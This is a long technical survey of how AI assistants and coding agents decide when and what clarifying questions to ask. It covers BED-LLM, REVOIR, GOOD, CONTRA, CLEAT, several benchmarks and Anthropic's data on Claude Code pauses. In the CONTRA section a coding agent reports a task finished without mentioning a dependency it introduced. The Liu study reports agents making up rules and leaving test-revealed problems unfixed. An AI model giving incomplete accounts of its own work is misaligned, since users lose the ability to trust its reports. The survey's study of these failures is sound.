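The paper's optimality proof requires that the person have a separate signal for every goal and lose nothing by signalling. An algorithm can check both conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. This is fast when the goals are two shapes, but far too slow when they are all the possible houses in Minecraft.

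The full result also requires the person to choose signals perfectly. When the robot in step 2 rarely errs, the right signal can have only a tiny benefit, and a person who overlooks small differences may send the wrong one. The paper's results are calculations for the block example, with no human participants. The paper argues for the method on the grounds that the robot responds more to what the person does, even with an imperfect model of that person. But this responsiveness can work against people who don't know the code. If someone wants the L and happens to place the third block at the side, the ordinary robot from the earlier example would finish the L, while the new one would build the other shape.

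## Language models that choose their own questions

The robot car described earlier could not ask about hard braking because its designers had given it no feature for braking. A language model can generate a question about braking without a list of features, ask it in ordinary words and understand the reply. It can also generate many useless questions, so it needs a way to choose which ones to ask.

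Early methods mostly let the language model choose its questions. GATE (2023) prompted a model to question the user, and STaR-GATE (2024) fine-tuned one on its successful conversations. In OPEN (2024), a language model supplied features. A conventional Bayesian model scored options by a weighted sum of those features and chose the questions. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) argue that unaided models often miss important information, and that OPEN's approach is hard to extend beyond preference learning. Their method, BED-LLM, uses a language model to generate hypotheses, questions and predicted answers, then asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

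### How BED-LLM picks a question

The main test was 20 Questions, a game in which a player has 20 yes-or-no questions to identify, say, a celebrity. The hidden celebrity plays the part of the user's goal, and the player has no list of possible targets. Each turn has five steps:

1. The language model names about 15 people who might be the target, following a prompt that asks for variety. People who survived the previous turn stay on the list.
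2. For each person and each earlier question, the model estimates how likely the recorded answer would be if that person were the target. The software drops anyone for whom a recorded answer had a probability below 20%.
3. Everyone left on the list gets the same probability.
4. The model proposes 15 questions that would divide these people into groups.
5. The model predicts the answer to each question for each person. The software uses these predictions to estimate the information gain, and asks the question with the highest estimate.

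With *N* people θ₁, …, θ_N on the list, the estimate is the formula the robots used, with simple averages over the list:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)\approx H\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n}P(a\mid q,\theta_n)\Big)-\frac1N\sum_{n}H\big(P(a\mid q,\theta_n)\big)$$

Suppose four people are left and two are European. If the model gives the correct answer to "Is this person European?" a probability of 98% for each person, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.14, so the gain is 0.86 bits. The model might give "yes" a probability of 50% for all four people when the question is "Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal?" Both terms are then 1 bit, so the gain is zero. Many earlier methods assumed that each target implies one definite answer, so they left out the second term and could rate the two questions equally.

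Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. BED-LLM had the highest success rate in all 18 combinations of model and category. These are the averages over the six models:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks without guidance | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Model reasons before each question | 44% | 41% | 34% |
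| Question that splits the hypotheses most evenly | 75% | 52% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 86% | 74% | 52% |
| BED-LLM, with the model judging which question is best | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| BED-LLM, with the model's raw hypotheses | 33% | 29% | 18% |

All six models date from 2024, so the first two rows are weak evidence of how well current models ask questions. The calculation also takes time. One model took about two and a half hours to play the 100 animal games with BED-LLM and 26 minutes without guidance.

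### Which of the model's probabilities to trust

The last row of the table gives the results without the checks in steps 1 to 3. The information-gain formula is the same, but the results are worse than with no formula because the beliefs that go into it are poor. In one game, the answers had established that the target was a man associated with civil rights, but GPT-4o-mini still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. In another test, 200 separate requests for a possible target mostly produced the same few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. BED-LLM removes names that contradict earlier answers and ignores how often the model repeats a name.

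BED-LLM does rely on the model to predict an answer once the target is given. That is much easier than estimating the probabilities of the targets themselves. For example, a model can more easily say whether Hugh Laurie is European than give a sensible probability for every celebrity who might fit three clues. Choudhury and colleagues also tested the reverse calculation, in which the model predicts an answer first and then gives probabilities to the targets. The two versions would be equivalent under Bayes' rule if the model's probabilities were consistent, but the reversed version succeeded in only 42% of games on average, compared with 71% for BED-LLM, and took 41 hours on the animal games.

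BED-LLM drops hypotheses that fail a check against earlier answers, so a single careless answer excludes the true goal at every later turn. Under Bayes' rule, that answer would only lower the true goal's probability, and later answers could raise it again. A user who changes their mind causes the same problem, since answers about the old goal can rule out the new one.

A second test concerned film preferences, which are much vaguer than the identity of a celebrity. A language model used the film ratings of 200 real people to write a paragraph about each person's taste, and another model played that person. The assistant asked five multiple-choice questions and recommended ten films, which the simulated person rated from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than an unguided model's, most clearly when the assistant and the simulated user were different kinds of model. Choosing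 the question with the least predictable answer did no better than leaving the choice to the model. A person's favourite ice cream, for example, is hard to predict, but knowing it doesn't help the assistant recommend films.

### Asking only when the answer is worth it

BED-LLM always asks its next question because the game allows 20. An assistant doing a job also has to decide whether to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR to make this decision using the value of information.

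Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. REVOIR works as follows:

1. A language model lists up to five readings of the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing by the total turns the scores into weights, so scores of 9 for the 1947 film and 6 for the remake become 0.6 and 0.4.
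2. The model drafts an answer and scores it under each reading. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. The model proposes five questions. For each question and each reading, it imagines the reply of a user who meant that reading.
4. After each imagined reply, it weights the readings again, drafts a new answer and scores it.
5. REVOIR asks the best question if the average score after the replies, minus the burden on the user, is higher than the value of acting now.

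Suppose an answer about the right film is worth 0.8 and one about the wrong film is worth nothing. Naming Gwenn at once has a 0.6 chance of answering about the right film, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A clear reply to a clarifying question would raise this to 0.8, so the question is worth asking if its burden is below 0.32.

When the user can correct a wrong answer, acting also provides information. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the largest weight, here 0.4. A correction would lead to an answer worth 0.8, so acting at once is now worth 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.80, and asking the question first adds no value.

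This shortcut ignores the answer's content. If the assistant names both actors and the answer is worth 0.7 under either reading, REVOIR still puts the chance of a correction at 40%. It calculates the value of acting as 0.7 + 0.32 = 1.02, which is more than the 0.8 possible if the assistant knew exactly what the user meant. The shortcut can therefore lead REVOIR to act too readily when its answers cover several readings.

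The burden also doesn't account for interrupting the user. In the experiment on ambiguous questions, it depended only on a message's length. It was 0 up to a set number of words, then rose to 1 at twice that number, so a short question added no burden.

### Ambiguous questions

For that experiment, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions with a reference answer for each meaning. The same language model both played the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, an assistant that answered immediately scored 0.49. One that had seen the reference answer and reworded it scored only 0.62, so there was little room for asking questions to improve the score.

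REVOIR scored 0.54 to 0.55 and asked an average of 1.9 to 5.6 questions, depending on the word limits. A version that used information gain scored 0.52 to 0.54 and asked 2.0 to 9.1. Considering the value of an answer therefore reduced the number of questions but improved the score only slightly. When there was no penalty for asking questions, another method scored higher by generating up to 20 possible responses at each turn, though it used several times as much computation. REVOIR had the best balance between correctness and burden on the user once the penalty for each question exceeded 0.008 points of correctness.

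When users could correct the assistant afterwards, REVOIR asked about half as many questions at every word limit, while the information-gain version asked about as many as before. Users made 1.2 to 1.3 corrections on average. The total number of questions and corrections was still lower than the earlier number of questions, except at the tightest limit, where the total rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

The simulated user was probably too strict. Nine people read logged conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Real users might therefore make fewer corrections. The nine readers judged finished conversations, so the study doesn't show how they would have replied to REVOIR's questions. The researchers also tested simulated users who declined to answer a fifth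 of the questions, with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR kept most of its advantage.

### Breakfast in a simulated kitchen

REVOIR's largest gains came on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an assistant makes breakfast in a text-based kitchen with over 230 objects. The simulated user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score is the share of these preferences that the breakfast satisfies.

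A language model does almost all of REVOIR's planning here. It writes a plan, predicts the kitchen's final state, and judges which preferences that state would satisfy. The most successful version of REVOIR keeps a separate probability for each of 16 statements, such as "prefers butter over oil".

There were 16 simulated users. In each round of testing, 12 were available for training or as examples, and the other four were new.

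| Assistant | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| STaR-GATE | 34.1% | 33.5% | 2 |
| Untrained model that may ask | 34.7% | 34.3% | 2 |
| Reflection-DPO, fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
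| Assistant told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With complete preference profiles of the familiar users in its prompt as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for Reflection-DPO, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In the 58.8% result, the examples included the profile of the user REVOIR was serving, so the results for new users are a better guide. For new users, REVOIR led by 13 points with the examples and by about 7 without them.

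The rule for deciding when to ask doesn't explain all of this. Another version of REVOIR used the same rule but assigned probabilities to six complete profiles instead of 16 separate statements. Without examples, it satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, about the same as an untrained model. As in 20 Questions, how the assistant represented its beliefs mattered at least as much as the formula that chose the questions.

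The penalty for each question was only 0.0005 points, so REVOIR stopped after about two because it estimated that another would add little benefit. Even an assistant given every preference failed to satisfy a third of them (bottom row), presumably because of mistakes in planning or cooking.

### Why reasoning models asked less

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary reasoning models, which decide whether to ask a question. On the ambiguous questions, GPT-5.4-mini asked very little when its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The researchers conclude that these models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer, without considering whether a question would help.

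Their evidence is the number of questions, which could have other explanations. A model may reason about the ambiguity and decide to cover every reading instead of asking. When asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from five versions. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions. The grading rewarded this strategy because it didn't penalise extra length or unwanted readings. If an answer that names both actors scores 0.7 and a perfectly targeted one scores 0.8, asking a question can add at most 0.1.

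The instructions may also have contributed. They told the models to ask only if a clarification would help substantially and, when corrections were possible, encouraged them to answer sooner and rely on the feedback. A model that reasons for longer may follow these instructions more closely.

Covering every reading is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.4-mini, which named only Gwenn. Its answers were also less accurate than REVOIR's, so it probably asked too little. Reading the models' reasoning would show whether they had considered asking. Penalising answers that cover unwanted readings would show whether the models ask more when that strategy no longer works.

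### Goals that emerge in conversation

The assistants described so far look for one target or one fixed set of preferences. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the user have a set of goals that can grow and shrink. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12, then add "no dairy". Once the flour is in the basket, buying it is no longer a goal. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

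Their assistant, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals after each round of conversation. In one version, the model then compares pairs of sets and judges which is more likely. A clear win adds 2 to a set's wins, and a clear loss adds 2 to its losses. GOOD estimates the set's true win rate as

$$\frac{\text{wins}+1}{\text{wins}+\text{losses}+2}$$

and acts on the set if this is at least 85% and the estimate is precise enough. Three clear wins and no losses give 7/8, or 87.5%, which is enough to act. This number is easy to inspect, but it isn't the probability that the user has those goals. A poor set can reach it by beating three worse ones.

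In GOOD, a language model chooses each topic and question based on the current goals, without calculating the question's information gain. The experiments therefore mainly test whether keeping an explicit list of goals helps. Language models played ten grocery shoppers and four owners of a household robot, and people recruited online rated the results. They gave GOOD's shopping baskets 75–77%, compared with 65% for an assistant that reread the whole conversation. On the robot tasks, they gave GOOD 62–63% and the other assistant 44%. GOOD was much slower, taking about 14 minutes on a robot task that the other assistant finished in four.

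GOOD had to discover the simulated users' goals gradually, but those goals never changed because each user had one written profile throughout.

### Planning one question ahead

BED-LLM and REVOIR both judge a question by its immediate effect. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, designed a version of 20 Questions to measure how much this lengthens the game. The hidden target is an item in a table with fixed attributes, and the software looks up each answer, so the player can know exactly which items remain. For small enough tables, a program can find the best possible strategy by working backwards from the end of the game. The measure is how many more questions a player needs than that strategy does.

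An example with eight restaurants shows how one-step planning can go wrong. The restaurants cover every combination of cheap or expensive, near or far, and quiet or noisy. A guide recommends the four that have at least two of the qualities cheap, near and quiet. The user has one restaurant in mind, and the assistant has to identify it. Asking about price, distance, noise or the guide's recommendation splits the eight in half, so each first question gives exactly one bit of information and a one-step rule rates them equally. If the assistant asks about price, distance and noise, it always needs three questions. If it starts with the recommendation, each of the other questions splits the remaining four restaurants three to one, and it needs 3.25 questions on average.

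This benchmark is based on active inference, which scores every action by its likely outcome and by how much it reduces uncertainty. When the player has no preference among the possible answers, the best-scoring question is the one with the highest information gain, which is also how BED-LLM chooses questions. Dutta and colleagues' stopping rule resembles the one for robots, in that the assistant asks only if the information gain exceeds the penalty for asking, converted into units of information. They also prove a more general rule that replaces information gain with the expected reduction in loss, as REVOIR does. The two rules agree if the assistant's final action is to state a probability for each goal and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true goal. Information gain is therefore the right measure when the assistant's job is to report what the user wants.

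### Real people's answers

In the restaurant example, the assistant's beliefs are correct and one-step planning adds a quarter of a question. It can add more when the beliefs are wrong. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) tested this on survey answers from 17,692 real people.

The hypotheses are 2,058 "personas", each based on a real American who had answered over 500 questions in another study. A language model predicted how each persona would answer 91 questions about values and beliefs, giving a probability to each of four possible answers. For a new person, the software starts with a probability for each persona, learned from the answers of about 70,000 other people, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every answer. The update is exact and fast because the list of personas is finite and the predictions are made in advance.

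The aim was to predict a person's answers to five of the questions after asking some of the other 86. The score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the software gave to the person's actual answer. Lower scores are better, and giving each of the four options equal probability scores 1.39.

| Questions asked | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best next question for each person | 1.019 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
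| Same questions for everyone | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.998 |

Choosing each question based on the person's earlier answers worked better than a fixed list for the first ten questions, but the fixed list did better from 15 questions onwards. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that no real person matches a persona exactly, so the adaptive method can settle too early on the wrong personas and then pick questions that refine the mistake. A fixed list avoids this because its questions don't depend on the early answers.

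Two other results support this explanation. When the software simulated people from the personas, the adaptive method stayed ahead until every question had been asked. With real people, 20 well-chosen questions gave better predictions than all 86, which shouldn't happen on average if the beliefs are sound. Planning several questions ahead with the same personas would not correct the error. The differences are small, though, since a score of 0.977 corresponds to giving the actual answer a probability of about 38%, and 0.999 to about 37%.

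The experiment also shows that a language model's uncertainty about answers can be useful. Wang and colleagues replaced each set of four probabilities with the model's single most likely answer and a 10% allowance for error. The fixed list's score then rose above 1.3 after about 30 questions, which is almost as bad as guessing. The near-certain predictions made the software settle on one persona after a few answers, and later answers could hardly change that choice.

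These people had already completed the whole survey, and the software only chose which of their answers to look up. The test therefore includes the inconsistency of real answers, but it does not show whether people would tolerate 20 questions from an assistant or answer the last as carefully as the first.

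## Coding agents given incomplete instructions

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit code and run programs. When a request leaves something out, the agent can ask the user, look for the answer in the project, or guess. If it guesses wrong, it may write a lot of code based on that guess and have to redo it. Researchers can measure the value of a question more easily in coding than in many other tasks, because they can test whether the finished program does what the user wanted.

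### A simulated client with hidden requirements

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CLAR*, based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Clients had paid at least $4,000 for each job. The language model GPT-6 Astra read the original conversations between clients and freelancers and extracted the requirements that mattered, about five per task. Each test then has four steps:

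1. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files. It questions a simulated client, played by a language model that knows every requirement but answers only what the agent asks.
2. When the agent decides that it knows enough, the software freezes the conversation and starts two separate runs from it.
3. In the coding run, the agent writes the program without further help. It passes the task only if the program passes every acceptance test.
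4. In the question run, the agent explains what the client wants, and a language model grades its answers.

The runs are separate because the grading questions could reveal requirements. For example, an agent asked which cancellations qualify for a refund learns that some don't.

Nine models passed between 39% and 67% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best, although it had also helped to write the tests, which may have given it an advantage. Two human reviewers checked the tasks for consistency. Li, Wang and colleagues also ran two cheaper models with no client and with the complete requirements:

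| Information available | Tasks passed, GPT-5.6 Luna | Tasks passed, GLM-5.3 Flash | Score for explaining requirements, Luna | Score for explaining requirements, Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial request and files only | 6% | 5% | 41% | 35% |
| Conversation with the client | 49% | 39% | 72% | 73% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% | 93% | 96% |

Asking questions helped the agents a great deal, but they stopped too soon. Although they could ask as many questions as they liked, in typical conversations the client fully disclosed only 34–54% of the requirements missing from the initial request. The agents could work out some of the rest from the files and from partial answers.

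Agents that understood a requirement usually implemented it. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its code met that requirement 86–91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34–68% when the explanation was wrong. In one task, Luna correctly explained that the program should reject malformed data but accept an empty history. But its code converted every input to a list, which turned a malformed input into a valid empty history.

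Passing a whole task is much harder than meeting most of its requirements. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of individual requirements. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed about 54% of tasks with five requirements. It passed 67%, so its failures tended to occur in the same tasks.

Asking is easier in this test than in practice, because agents are told to clarify important details and the simulated client always has the answer. The client still made mistakes. A second copy of the same language model checked the client's 4,418 replies before the agent saw them and flagged 561 for revision, just over half of which were wrong. Without this check, some of the client's errors would have counted against the agents.

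### What it costs to ask

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measures how quickly agents get the information they need. It includes three vague versions of each of 750 small programming problems. One omits the goal, another omits technical requirements, and the third replaces a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user supplies a missing detail whenever the agent asks about it.

Guessing worked badly on these problems. The older model GPT-4o wrote a correct program for 89% of the clear versions it attempted and only 9% of the vague ones. But extra rounds of questions also take up the user's time, so Li, Wu and Chang gave less credit for details that agents recovered later. If *n* details are missing and the agent recovers detail *i* in turn *t*ᵢ, its score is

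$$\mathrm{EAR}=\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{recovered}}\frac{1}{\log_2(t_i+1)}$$

A detail counts as 1 if the agent recovers it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second, 0.5 in the third and 0 if the agent never recovers it. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements in an average of 1.5 turns and scored 0.72. Two Qwen models each recovered 64%, but Qwen3-Coder needed 1.6 turns and scored 0.46, while Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4 turns and scored 0.37. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the data type, wait for the answer, and then identify that it also needed the sort order.

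This score penalises extra turns but not needless questions, so an agent that sent 20 questions in one turn, 18 of them pointless, could still get full marks, even though the user would have to read them all. Detecting needless questions requires some tasks with complete instructions.

In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 80 such tasks. OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, asked at least one question on 32.5% of them, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did so on only 5%. Both used the same small language model. On tasks with missing information, however, OpenHands asked only 8% of the questions it needed to, and Claude Code 6%.

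### Questions whose answers change the program

Fang and colleagues designed CONTRA to find more of the necessary questions without adding many useless ones. Suppose a user asks for a function that removes repeated names from a list. CONTRA works as follows:

1. A language model generates as many distinct questions as it can, each with two plausible answers. It might ask whether the result should keep the original order or be alphabetical, and whether to keep the first or last copy of a repeated name.
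2. The model discards questions that don't concern the program's behaviour or that the request already answers. To discard a question as answered, it must quote the relevant words.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other. It runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
4. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, two or more programs in each group agree on an output and the groups' outputs differ.
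5. After each reply, it chooses another of these questions or stops. It can ask up to five.

Suppose a program removes duplicates from the list "Zoe, Adam, Zoe". If it keeps the original order and the first copy of each name, it returns "Zoe, Adam". If it sorts alphabetically, it returns "Adam, Zoe", so the question about order passes the test. The question about which copy to keep also passes, because keeping the last copy in the original order returns "Adam, Zoe". If the user then asks for alphabetical order, the choice of copy no longer matters, so CONTRA should drop that question.

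An older method, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs directly from the request and asks a question when they behave differently, so a programming error can look like an ambiguity in the request. CONTRA reduces this risk by linking each difference to a particular question and requiring at least two programs to agree.

The main test used 419 incomplete requests and the 80 complete ones. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that matched a new item on a reference list of necessary questions, and recall is the share of the list that the agent asked about. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. These are averages over four language models:

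| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides whether to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume, where an extra model reviews the decision | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA still missed most of the necessary questions. More than half of those it asked weren't on the list of necessary questions, though some may have been useful. Running the programs also eliminated some good questions. With GPT-5-mini, removing this step raised recall from 34.6% to 38.9% but lowered precision from 36.2% to 28.0%.

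Better questions hardly improved the final programs. With CONTRA, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a correct program for 57.3% of incomplete requests, compared with 56.1% for the best alternative. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 64.6% and 64.0%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Agents may often guess the missing details correctly, or fail for reasons that the user's answers wouldn't fix.

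Fang and colleagues also made a plugin for Claude Code that reviews the agent's decisions after it has written code. In one demonstration, the agent added support for the Brotli compression format to a web library and reported that it had finished, but didn't mention that Brotli needs a newer version of another package than the library requires. The plugin listed this and four other decisions. On 40 small tasks it listed 262 decisions, 116 of which were missing from the agent's own reports. Reviewing decisions afterwards avoids interrupting the user, but the agent may have to redo some of its work.

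### Training an agent on the value of asking

CONTRA checks whether an answer changes a program, but not whether the change helps the user. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures that benefit by having an agent try both asking and not asking. It learns a question's value from the results, whereas REVOIR has a language model estimate it. CLEAT's experiments cover travel planning, customer service and other conversational tasks, but not coding.

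During training, the software stops a simulated conversation at some point *h* and continues it several times with the same hidden goal. In some continuations, the agent first asks a particular question *z*. In the others, it carries on as it normally would. The estimated value of the question is the difference between the average results:

$$\hat g(h,z)=\bar U_{\text{ask }z}-\bar U_{\text{carry on}}$$

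An agent that carries on may still ask its own questions, so the value of *z* is only what it adds. Huang and colleagues call this added value the "residual query value".

They give the example of choosing between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Suppose an agent picks the right flight in two runs out of four without asking a question. If it asks which airline the user prefers, it learns something about the user but still picks the right flight only twice, so the question is worth nothing. If it asks when the user has to arrive, it picks the right flight in all four runs, so that question is worth 0.5, the increase in its success rate.

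A small model called the controller learns to predict these differences, while the agent learns from the same runs how to ask questions and use the answers. The controller then chooses questions to try in the next round of training. The software also tries some questions without the controller's guidance, in case the controller has undervalued them. Training has to keep measuring the value of each question because it can change as the agent learns. A question has no value if the agent ignores the answer, and little if the agent has learned to manage without it. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

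With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings. It succeeded on 63.7% of travel tasks, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. Some margins were much smaller, as in telecoms customer service, where it scored 24.9% against 24.2%. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller after its initial training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they tested.

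When the controller instead chose training questions by estimated information gain, scores were lower in all six settings. In two customer-service settings, they were lower than with no guidance, possibly because informative questions used up turns that the agent needed for the task.

The method depends on returning to the same point in a conversation with the same goal, which is easy with a simulated user but hard with a real one. It would also take a lot of computation for large coding tasks, since the agent would have to build the software several times for every comparison.

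### Asking early or late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of information changes during a long task. They removed one piece of information from the instructions and supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions it usually needed with complete instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measured only how much the information helped at each point. The table gives the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded, for tasks that involve using software tools and for coding:

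| Missing information | Nothing missing | Supplied at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input data, tool use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, coding | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input data, coding | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal lost about three-quarters of its benefit between the 10% and 30% points. In the coding tasks, however, learning the goal even at the 90% point raised the success rate from 46% to 71%, which contradicts Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that information arriving after the halfway point is worse than none. Late information probably helps in coding partly because an agent can edit code it has already written.

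The coding results are rough because each row covers fewer than 25 combinations of task and model. They also understate the importance of timing, because they include tasks that need only one action, for which all five points coincide. Agents wasted more work when information came late, taking an average of 10 unnecessary actions before receiving it at the 90% point and fewer than one at the 10% point.

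Agents that could choose when to ask questions tended to ask late or not at all. In a simulated company, three models from 2025 differed widely: GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude 50%.

Li, Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence for asking early in software projects. Luna and Flash passed 49% and 39% of tasks when they had to finish asking before they started coding. When they could switch between asking and coding, they passed 26% and 13%, and they explained the requirements less accurately. The researchers suggest that the agents confused assumptions they had already abandoned with the current requirements. The human freelancers in the original jobs also learned most of the requirements missing from the initial request early on, with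 an average of 69% emerging in the first quarter of the conversation.

### Requirements the user doesn't know

Asking the user questions won't recover a requirement they haven't thought of. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real conversations with coding agents and found that 56% of the initial instructions omitted something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project.

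Liu and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation has been lost. An agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice. Asking the owner wouldn't help much, because the owner doesn't know this. They argue that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the user needs and combine it with evidence from the code, the records and its own experiments.

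They built 64 software and research tasks to measure this ability. Each task has five requirements that the agent can discover from the project, and the initial instruction covers at most two of them. The simulated user can answer questions but has only a partial understanding of the task. After a failed delivery, the user describes a visible consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent can try again, up to four deliveries in all. The table shows how often five of the models met all five requirements:

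| Model | Complete instructions, one delivery | Partial instructions, first delivery | Partial instructions, within four deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64% | 11% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78% | 11% | 31% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75% | 22% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81% | 25% | 61% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81% | 28% | 63% |

The eight strongest models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower on the first delivery when the instructions were partial. Prompting them to treat the instructions as evidence, rather than as complete, raised the share of individual requirements they met on the first delivery by 16 to 34 points. Making agents write a plan first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested, partly because the agents stopped investigating too early.

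Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts. In 25, the agent made up a rule instead of using the one documented in the project. In 21, a test the agent ran showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. In another 11, it fixed the case the user had reported but not the underlying rule.

These tasks favour agents that look beyond the instruction, because every partial instruction leaves something out. The score counts the requirements an agent meets, so unwanted additions don't lower it unless they break one of the five requirements. In the real conversations, 44% of initial instructions were complete, and an agent that always assumed something was missing could annoy those users with changes they hadn't asked for.

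### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from real use and grouped them by task complexity. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

That factor of two compares hard tasks with easy ones, not Claude's pauses with users' interruptions. Anthropic made the second comparison separately and found that pauses were more frequent and rose faster as tasks became more complex. In a later post about building trustworthy agents, Anthropic adds that users interrupted complex tasks only slightly more often than simple ones.

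The company had Claude classify the reasons for samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
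| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in eight of Claude's stops was to clarify a vague or incomplete request, though some of the choices it offered between approaches may also have depended on preferences users had not stated. In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied context or corrections, and Claude might have avoided some of these interruptions by asking.

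The number of interruptions is a poor measure of how many mistakes an agent makes, because it also depends on how people supervise the agent. New users interrupted about 5% of Claude's turns and experienced users about 9%. But experienced users were about twice as likely to let Claude work without approving each action. Someone who approves every action can stop a mistake before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt.

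Claude pauses partly because Anthropic trains it in ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing over making an assumption. The constitution Anthropic uses in training also favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed". The company recognises that an agent is of little use if it pauses at every possible question, but may misread what the user wants if it never pauses.

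Anthropic interprets the higher rate of questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude is somewhat aware of its own uncertainty, but complex tasks also involve more decisions to ask about. Anthropic cautions that Claude may pause at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan for approval before it starts, may affect the figures. How often Claude pauses therefore doesn't show whether the pauses were warranted. Researchers would need to compare the result of each pause with what would have happened if Claude had carried on. Huang and colleagues did this with simulated users, but the record of a real session contains only one of the two outcomes.

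## Shopping and service agents whose users change their minds

The coding agents did better when they asked their questions before starting work, because their users' requirements stayed the same. When a goal can change, an early answer may be out of date by the time the agent acts on it.

Suppose a shopper wants one of two things, and the agent is 90% sure which. Between one turn and the next, the goal switches to the other thing with probability *h* = 0.1. If the agent hears nothing new, its belief *b* in the first goal becomes

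$$b'=(1-h)\,b+h\,(1-b)$$

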